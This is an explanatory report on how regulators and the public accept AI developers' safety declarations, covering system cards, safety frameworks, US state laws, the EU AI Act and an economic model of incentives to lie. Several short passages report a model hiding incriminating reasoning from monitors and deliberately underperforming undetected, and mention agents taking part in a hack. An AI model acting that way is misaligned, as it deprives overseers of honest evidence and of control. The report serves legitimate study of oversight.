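# Accepting AI Developers' Safety Declarations Without Verification

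## What it means to accept a declaration without checking it

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released an AI model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, stated that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level on its scale of hacking ability, and that the company had strengthened its protections to match. OpenAI had drawn up the scale, placed the model on it and decided that the protections were good enough for release.

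Much of the governance of advanced AI relies on declarations that nobody has to confirm beforehand. A company reports which tests it ran, what they showed and which precautions it took, and governments, customers and the public act on the report. Many other fields work the same way. A tax office, for example, typically accepts a return when it arrives and examines a small share of returns afterwards. AI differs because so much may depend on the declarations and outsiders can see so little of the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

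A declaration is a formal statement that a party (the declarant) makes about its own conduct, product or intentions, and on which others rely. Here the declarant is usually an AI developer, and the recipient is a regulator, a government or the public. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for testing and certification, defines a declaration more narrowly as a "first-party attestation", which is a supplier's statement, issued after a review and a decision, that something meets stated requirements. So even if no outsider checks a declaration, the declarant ought to have checked it. A company that signs before it tests has not made a declaration in this sense. People often call a first-party attestation "self-certification", but Electropedia's *first-party attestation*, an entry in an online dictionary of technical terms, lists that word as deprecated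 because readers may confuse it with a statement from a certification body.

Developers also declare intentions, such as holding a model back if it proves too dangerous. ISO/IEC use "verification" for claims about events that have already occurred or results already obtained. For claims about future use, they use the weaker term "validation", which means confirming that the claim is plausible. Unlike a published test score, which is already true or false, a promise to pause can't be broken until the developer should have paused.

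Verifying an AI developer's declaration means checking it against evidence the developer does not control. Someone who reads a company's test report closely and finds that the figures add up has not verified it, because every figure came from the company. An audit is verification by an independent party who has access to non-public information and reports against stated criteria. A university laboratory that tries to break a model through its public website may well verify some of the developer's claims, but it is not conducting an audit, because it sees only what any customer sees.

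### Who does the checking

In first-party checking, the supplier checks its own product. For example, a coffee pot maker tests a sample in its own laboratory and signs a declaration that the pot meets an electrical safety standard. In second-party checking, a user or someone acting for users does the check, as when a hotel chain that wants several hundred pots sends someone to try out a batch before it pays. In third-party checking, a laboratory that neither makes the pots nor wants to use them does the check. American rules require third-party checking for some goods. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of children's products, which need independent safety tests.

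ISO/IEC count a consultant's work as first-party if the consultant acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control. They count regulators that protect consumers as second parties, because a regulator represents the people who will use the product. Both points apply to AI. OpenAI reports "internal and external jailbreak testing" of Astra (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). The word "external" is not enough to classify this testing, because the classification depends on who chose the tests, who could stop them and who decided what to publish.

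The scope of the check also matters. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the cord and not the heating element is not enough to give confidence in the pot's electrical safety. The maker could still truthfully declare that the pot met the standard.

### Does anyone have to check first?

A face-value regime is a set of rules under which a declaration takes effect without anyone having to check it first. The declaration takes effect by allowing something to go ahead, such as the release of a model, the departure of a shipment or the sale of shares. People confuse three situations under this heading.

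Sometimes the recipient of a declaration has no right to see the evidence behind it. This is usually true of purely voluntary pledges. Outsiders can still test the finished product, and employees can still talk, but no one can demand the test logs.

Some declarations take effect at once but may be checked later. Tax returns work this way, and so do declarations under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), the companies, which hold much of the expertise, devise their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. Having that power does not mean they have used it, though the report's title could suggest otherwise.

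Some rules require a check first. In the United States, for example, a radio transmitter needs a certificate from a body that the Federal Communications Commission has approved, and the maker's own declaration is not enough. Such rules fall outside the face-value category.

Regimes are harder to classify when they allow a check before release but don't require one. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, PPC Land reported, so a developer can skip the review and release anyway. This makes it a face-value regime, even though a government expert may examine a model before the public sees it. A regime that requires developers to hire an auditor is also a face-value one, unless the release has to wait for the auditor's findings.

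Whether this is a problem depends on the product. According to Carnahan and Phelps, engineers and regulators generally consider a supplier's declaration suitable for ordinary goods when the consequences of failure are low, when there are suitable penalties for putting a bad product on the market, "and/or" when there are ways to remove it. The "and/or" makes it unclear whether one condition is enough. For children's products, the US regulator combines independent tests with civil and criminal penalties, market surveillance and a recall system.

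Frontier AI fits the rule badly. According to OpenAI, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without a human directing each step, if it has suitable tools and access. The consequences of a failure there would not be low, so accepting a declaration would have to depend on penalties and removal. Removal is in one respect easier than with coffee pots, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for every customer at once. But if someone steals the model, or the company publishes it for download, the company can no longer recall it.

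### Frontier developers and the documents they publish

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Each law sets its own threshold, based on the amount of computation or on revenue. Brundage and colleagues instead count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. They don't count a firm as a developer if it builds a product on someone else's model without significantly extending its capabilities.

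These companies make most of their safety declarations in two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests each new model for, what level of ability would be dangerous, and what precautions it commits to take if a model reaches that level. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. When Astra reached the Critical level, the precautions included stricter isolation inside OpenAI, encryption of the model's saved versions, and monitoring of everything the model did, including its written reasoning.

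A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its test results and safeguards. Some are more than 200 pages long. A card is mostly claims about past tests and the company's judgement of what the results mean, while a framework is mostly statements of intent.

For the most part, the developer designs, runs and interprets those tests. It also decides whether a result crosses its own threshold, and it writes the report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 shows how one of these judgements can depend on another. Anthropic had assessed an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, meaning the risk that a model acts against its makers' intentions. It then reported that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties, which offers little reassurance to a reader who doubted the assessment of Fable 5. OpenAI's overview makes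 a similar comparison. In a simulation that used more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, which was also an OpenAI model.

Outsiders do some testing. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found problems that developers then fixed before release. Developers also often quote outside findings in their system cards. But when outsiders see non-public material, it is usually under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues are just as concerned about pressure inside the companies, where a safety team may have to narrow its tests or sign off early to meet a launch date.

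None of this makes the documents dishonest, and the Astra overview includes findings that a company intent on flattering its product would have left out. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there, which makes the model harder to monitor. It also reported that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Such admissions are a reason to give a developer some credit, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because readers cannot compare them with whatever was left out. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Frameworks have the same weakness. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* starts from the problem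 that outsiders may have no good way to know whether a company is following its own policy.

The text of a declaration can also change after people have begun to rely on it. OpenAI (2026) keeps a log of changes in Astra's system card. On 22 September it noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests and added new results. On 29 September, within four weeks of the release, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on software agents that run on Astra, which the card had not covered at launch. Keeping a public log is good practice, but the company still decides what to include in it.

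### From pledges to laws

Governments began by asking AI developers for voluntary safety commitments. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained them from leading developers, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed a similar set that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. None of these pledges gave a regulator the power to check whether a company had kept them.

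A federal requirement existed alongside the pledges until Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute sums up the three states' laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws require companies to publish documents they once published by choice, but the testing behind those documents is largely unchanged.

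In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads or founders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) put its length at under 400 words, with four substantive points. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The accord says that it may make sense, over time, to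 turn the steps into law.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that came in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. This sequence is odd because ISO/IEC expect the requirements to exist before an audit begins, so that the auditor knows what to look for, and here the auditor may start a month before the standards are in place. The companies will write those standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and neither the accord nor the June order requires a company to wait for anyone's findings before a release.

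A developer in OpenAI's position on 3 September can therefore still publish its own safety verdict on the day it releases the model. When can recipients take such a declaration at face value, and when does it need verification, an audit or a penalty to back it?

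## What frontier AI developers declare, and to whom

From January 2027, a large developer that releases a model across the United States and Europe will have to make statements about the model to the public, to agencies in three American states and to the European Commission. It may also still have commitments to the White House and to the governments that met in Seoul in 2024. Legislators have set the topics and deadlines for the required statements and defined what counts as a catastrophe, but they have mostly let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

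| Regime | What the developer declares | Who writes the standard | Recipient | Recipient's means of checking | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | That it tests models before release, guards unreleased ones and reports their abilities and limits | The White House and the companies, in general terms | US government, public | None | July 2023, no legal force |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A safety framework with danger thresholds | Each developer | Governments, public | None | May 2024, no legal force |
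| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (2026) | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Each developer | White House, public | An auditor whom the developer hires | September 2026, no legal force |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, a report with each model, risks from internal use, incidents | Each developer, on ten topics set by law | Public, Office of Emergency Services | Office reviews incident reports but has no express power to inspect; Attorney General can sue | 1 January 2026 |
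| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, plus ownership and contacts | Each developer, on the same topics; a state office can add reporting rules | Public, new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, with costs charged to large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York | Each developer, on the same topics | Public, state emergency management agency, Attorney General | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
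| EU AI Act | That a model has passed a computing threshold; technical documentation; serious incidents | EU legislators, in general terms | European Commission's AI Office | Can demand documents, test models and order a withdrawal | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework and a risk report on each model | Independent experts; each developer sets its own risk thresholds | AI Office | As under the AI Act | August 2025, for developers that sign |

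### Promises to governments

Seven companies signed the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to report publicly on what the models could and could not do, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public" as one of the aims. The commitments did not define "safe", so a company that thought its product safe enough to sell could consider the promise kept.

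The safety frameworks that companies pledged in Seoul were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each had to state the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and how the company would stay below it. Companies also pledged not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company chose its own level and could withhold details that were commercially sensitive or whose disclosure would add to the risk.

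Later summits did not produce stronger safety commitments. The Paris summit ended with a general declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which Britain and the United States declined to sign. In Delhi in February 2026, developers pledged to share statistics on how people use AI and to improve how they test their models in more languages.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest American pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promise to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment and to give their oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start.

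The public cannot see the standard for the voluntary government reviews under the June 2026 executive order. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House discussed the rules for these reviews in early August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published the rules in September. If a developer announces that its model went through this review, readers cannot know what the review involved.

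### Three state laws with a common core

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in effect until 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws begin to apply. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which is no longer in force, used the same figure. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has much greater obligations.

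Under this split, a start-up with billions in investment and little revenue could train the most powerful model in the world and have to give the public only a short report. The report would list the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, forms of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. The start-up would also have to tell the state about critical incidents, but it would not have to give anyone a safety framework or an account of its risk tests.

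The safety duties concern catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model has to do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
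- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude large total losses from smaller, unconnected incidents. If a model carried out two thousand unconnected thefts of $1 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no theft would come near the threshold.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, its use of outside testers and the risks of using its own models inside the company. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, rather than meet a minimum standard, so a company that rarely uses outside testers could presumably comply by saying so. The developer can also change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30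 days of any material change.

The developer must also publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. A system card counts as this report. California officials do not have to read it before the model is released.

Some declarations go only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers can also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redactions where they can and keep the unredacted versions for five years, but SB 53 gives the Office no express right to ask for them.

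New York started with a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced much of the text with California's and aligned the Act's coverage with that of SB 53. The original had applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

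As amended, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from SB 53 in ways that could matter. It requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the law, partly funded by large developers. The office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It must also agree to a developer's timetable for reporting on internal use, which developers can set themselves in California.

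New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Act requires the statement to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but nothing about safety, so for now a company can comply without showing that any model is safe. The office can ask for more in the form it prescribes, so the requirement could become more demanding later.

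Illinois adopted the same core rules and added a yearly independent audit of large developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audit requirement and the duty to publish a framework take effect a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify the claims more easily.

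These laws apply to developers regardless of where they have their head office. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in practice means every major developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers call the result a de facto national standard.

Whether the laws apply depends on how much computing was used to train a model, which the developer knows best. Companies rarely publish this figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. Crowell & Moring put the number of models above 10^26 operations at a handful, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If a company concludes that its model falls just below the threshold, it files nothing, and the state may never learn that the model was close. California's legislators seem to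 have seen this problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

### Self-notification in the European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the strictest European duties but outside all three state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that seemingly small disagreements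 over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

Even the notification relies on the company's word. The Commission's guidelines let developers choose how to estimate their computing, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore exceed the notification threshold even if its honest estimate is just below it.

Once a model counts as a systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, but independent experts supplied it in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Most of the big American developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that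 doesn't sign still has the legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice send a safety framework and a risk report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI. The public gets less than in California, because the Code asks for published summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. But the AI Office can demand the evidence behind what developers declare, while the much larger audience that American state law relies on has almost no access to it.

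The European Commission has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. The duties had applied for a year by then, but the Commission could not fine a developer for ignoring them. It can now require documents, run its own evaluation of a model, ask for access to the source code and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The AI Act is still not a licensing system, because a developer can notify the Commission, send in its report and release the model without waiting for an answer.

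### Incident reports

An incident report is also a declaration. Under the state laws, the developer gives the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The developer first decides whether the event qualifies, and sends no report if it decides that it doesn't. Outsiders therefore can't tell a company that has had no incidents from one that has read the definition narrowly.

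California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also includes loss of control over a model, theft of its weights, or tampering with them, if any of these causes death or injury. A model's deception of its own developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

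The theft of the weights of a developer's best model by a foreign intelligence service is one of the main events that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. But if nobody has died or been hurt, the clause on stolen weights does not require the developer to tell any of the three states. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report the same theft.

In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in of that kind, with no injuries and damage far below a billion dollars, would probably count under the state definition only if the model had also deceived its developer.

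The reporting deadlines differ more than the definitions do. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). If engineers find clear evidence of an incident at noon on Monday 4 January 2027, the New York and Illinois reports are due by noon on Thursday, and the California report is due by 19 January. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. California's SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require a report to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

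In the EU, the AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines that depend on the harm. A signatory has two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten after a death and 15 after other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Developers may still be unsure whether they have to report an event at all. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two cases from 2026, one at the software library RubyGems in May and the other at an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the first, and it has not said whether it reported the second to the AI Office. LawAI attributes this at least partly to legal uncertainty about the scope of the duty. That explanation is charitable but plausible, though a regulator that receives no report can't tell whether a developer was unsure of its duty or was concealing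 the incident.

The public learns little from the state reports, which all three laws exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The agencies will publish yearly summaries with the companies' names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Members of the public can report incidents through the same channels as developers, which gives the agencies a second source. The agencies must review what developers send, but reviewing what the public sends is optional.

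### Why legislators chose to trust first

California had considered a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, outlined an approach called "trust but verify". SB 53's opening findings endorse the group's principles.

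In their Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues explain SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a government that regulates early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later, and it relies on the companies for that evidence because they know most about their own models. This reasoning has some merit, since a list of compulsory tests from 2025 would already look dated. Ziosi and colleagues note that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed had been documented within a year.

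Legislators could also build on existing practice. The findings in SB 53 state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Making this practice compulsory took less work than inventing a new system, and it was harder for the companies to oppose. The revenue threshold kept the burden off smaller firms. The legislature's stated intent was to create more transparency, but it did not claim that disclosure would be enough, adding that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

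Most of the evidence comes from the companies that the next law would regulate. If their declarations leave out the worst results, the legislature will draw the wrong conclusions, and with more confidence than if it had no evidence. Verification is supposed to prevent this, but SB 53 gives government bodies few ways to do it. The Office of Emergency Services receives documents and reviews incident reports, but the statute does not authorise it to run tests or inspect a company's records. The Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers or gather evidence in a lawsuit. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

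An audit would have filled part of this gap. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but the final text dropped the requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates pushed for an audit requirement in California and New York but got it in neither state. Illinois delayed its own audit requirement until 2028, which leaves time for an auditing profession to develop.

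The strength of the argument from expertise depends on whether governments lack experts by necessity or by choice. President Trump took the first view when he announced the September accord, telling reporters that the models were complex and that it was very hard for outsiders to get into them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* takes the second, and argues for compulsory vetting before release and proper funding for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which it says people across the political spectrum generally agree is understaffed. Third Way's view is more convincing, since the centre's tests have already found problems that developers then fixed. But governments do lack experts for now, and they recruit from the same small pool as the companies. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic,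 and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

### What Congress could change

Federal legislation could replace much of this. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would set federal requirements for frontier models and preempt (override) state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks its preemption is so broad that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

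Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models, and it too would override state AI laws. The power to block models could end the practice of accepting developers' safety declarations at face value for the most dangerous releases, but only if someone in government examined the model in time.

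Neither draft had become law by the end of September. Duball reported then that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

State laws already provide for a future federal standard. California and New York can let developers meet a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state one, if it is at least as strict. The standard can be a guidance document or a statute, and a developer opts in by declaring that it intends to comply. Illinois offers a similar option for its whole law, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. These provisions help only where federal law leaves the state laws in force. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, even if the federal rule is weaker, so publishing a safety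 framework could become voluntary again.

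## When it pays a developer to declare truthfully

A company has to decide how truthful to make a safety declaration, whether the law requires it or the company volunteers it. Suppose a developer finds shortly before a launch that one of its safeguards is unreliable. It can postpone the launch, launch on time and admit the flaw, or launch on time and declare that the safeguard works. Economists who study law enforcement treat this kind of choice as a comparison between what the developer would gain by lying and what it would probably lose. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) surveys this theory, including complications such as mistakes and repeat offenders.

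### What a false declaration is worth

Call the gain from a false declaration g. It may be revenue from an earlier launch, or the cost of safety work that the developer skipped. Call the chance of exposure p, the fine F, and the value of the trust and business that exposure would destroy L. A developer that lies collects g in any case, and with probability p it then loses F + L. On average it ends up with g − p(F + L), so a false declaration pays when

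g > p(F + L)

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion for the three months to 30 September 2026, which is about $1.29 billion a week. If releasing a model early is worth 1 per cent of one week's revenue, g is about $12.9 million. A fine of $1 million, the most that California can impose for one violation of SB 53, would not deter a developer of this size even if exposure were certain, because the developer would still gain $11.9 million by lying. If the chance of exposure were one in ten, the fine and the lost business together would have to reach $129 million before lying stopped paying.

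The table gives the total loss, F + L, that would cancel the gain under other assumptions.

| Value of the earlier release (g) | Exposure certain | 10% chance of exposure | 1% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of one week's revenue ($12.9 million) | $12.9 million | $129 million | $1.29 billion |
| 10% of one week's revenue ($129 million) | $129 million | $1.29 billion | $12.9 billion |
| 10% of four weeks' revenue ($517 million) | $517 million | $5.17 billion | $51.7 billion |

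These figures are illustrative and are not evidence that Anthropic has ever considered such a lie. The $12.9 million is also revenue, not profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so an extra dollar of sales may have added little to its earnings. Nolan gives an operating margin of 15 per cent, excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges. At that margin, $12.9 million in sales would produce about $1.9 million in operating profit, which is still more than the fine. But a company may also want an early release for reasons that don't appear in that week's sales, such as keeping customers from moving to a rival.

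Lost business matters far more here than the fine. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure and a $1 million fine, the lost business, L, has to reach $128 million for truthful declaration to pay. That is less than one day of Anthropic's revenue, so a developer that expected a scandal to cost it a full day's sales would have a reason to tell the truth. A scandal might not cost that much, because customers who have built products on a model can't switch overnight. They may also care little about a false safety claim if the danger falls mostly on other people, as it would with a model that helps someone build a weapon. A false claim about reliability or data protection would probably drive away more of them.

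The formula covers only deliberate lies. A developer that believes a wrong test result isn't weighing g against a possible loss, though a large possible loss gives it a reason to check the result before it signs.

### How often a regulator would have to audit

Suppose that only an audit can bring a lie to light. If the regulator audits a share a of all declarations, and an audit detects a falsehood with probability d, the chance of exposure is a × d. Lying stops paying once a × d × (F + L) is at least as large as g, so the minimum audit rate is

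a = g / (d(F + L))

With a gain of $12.9 million, a total loss of $129 million and audits that catch half of all falsehoods, the regulator has to audit one declaration in five. If the total loss is only $20 million, the formula gives 1.29. A result above 1 means that even auditing every declaration is not enough, so the regulator has to improve its audits or increase the loss from being caught. With a $1 million fine, no lost business and audits that catch every falsehood, the result is 12.9, so auditing every developer would still not deter the lie.

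Employees who talk and researchers who test the finished product can also expose a lie. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one of them does, independently of any audit, the audit rate needed in the first example falls from one in five to about one in ten.

A tax office has to worry about the audit rate because it receives millions of returns. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could audit them all, at least for their most powerful models, and would gain little from choosing carefully whom to audit. Its problem is more likely to be how much an audit can detect and how much a developer loses when a lie is detected.

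A check that has to come before the release works differently, because it can remove the gain itself. If the check catches the falsehood, the early release never happens. The developer collects g only if the check misses the falsehood, which has a probability of 1 − d, so lying pays when

(1 − d)g > d(F + L)

If a lie would gain a developer $12.9 million and a check before release catches nine falsehoods in ten, a total loss of about $1.4 million when caught is enough to deter the lie. An equally good audit after release would require a loss of about $14 million. If the check before release never failed, no penalty would be necessary. But truthful developers have to wait for the check too, and if it delays them by as much time as the lie would have saved, each of them loses the same $12.9 million on every release.

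### Claims with and without proof

A developer gains nothing from a lie unless somebody believes it, and sensible recipients know that developers have a reason to exaggerate. Game theorists call a claim "cheap talk" when the recipient can't check it and the sender faces no direct penalty for lying.

Suppose three developers have models with safety scores of 1, 2 and 3, where 3 is the safest. Each developer knows its own score, but customers know only that there is one model with each score, and they pay in proportion to the score they expect. If customers believed any developer that claimed a 3, all three would claim a 3. Customers would expect this and value every model at the average, 2. The safest developer would then earn no more than if it had made no claim, and the least safe would earn twice what it would if customers knew its score.

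In cheap talk, a sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same outcome, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the recipient can learn nothing useful, which is known as "babbling". *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows that in the cases in between, the sender in effect divides the possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval contains the real one. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the sender reveals.

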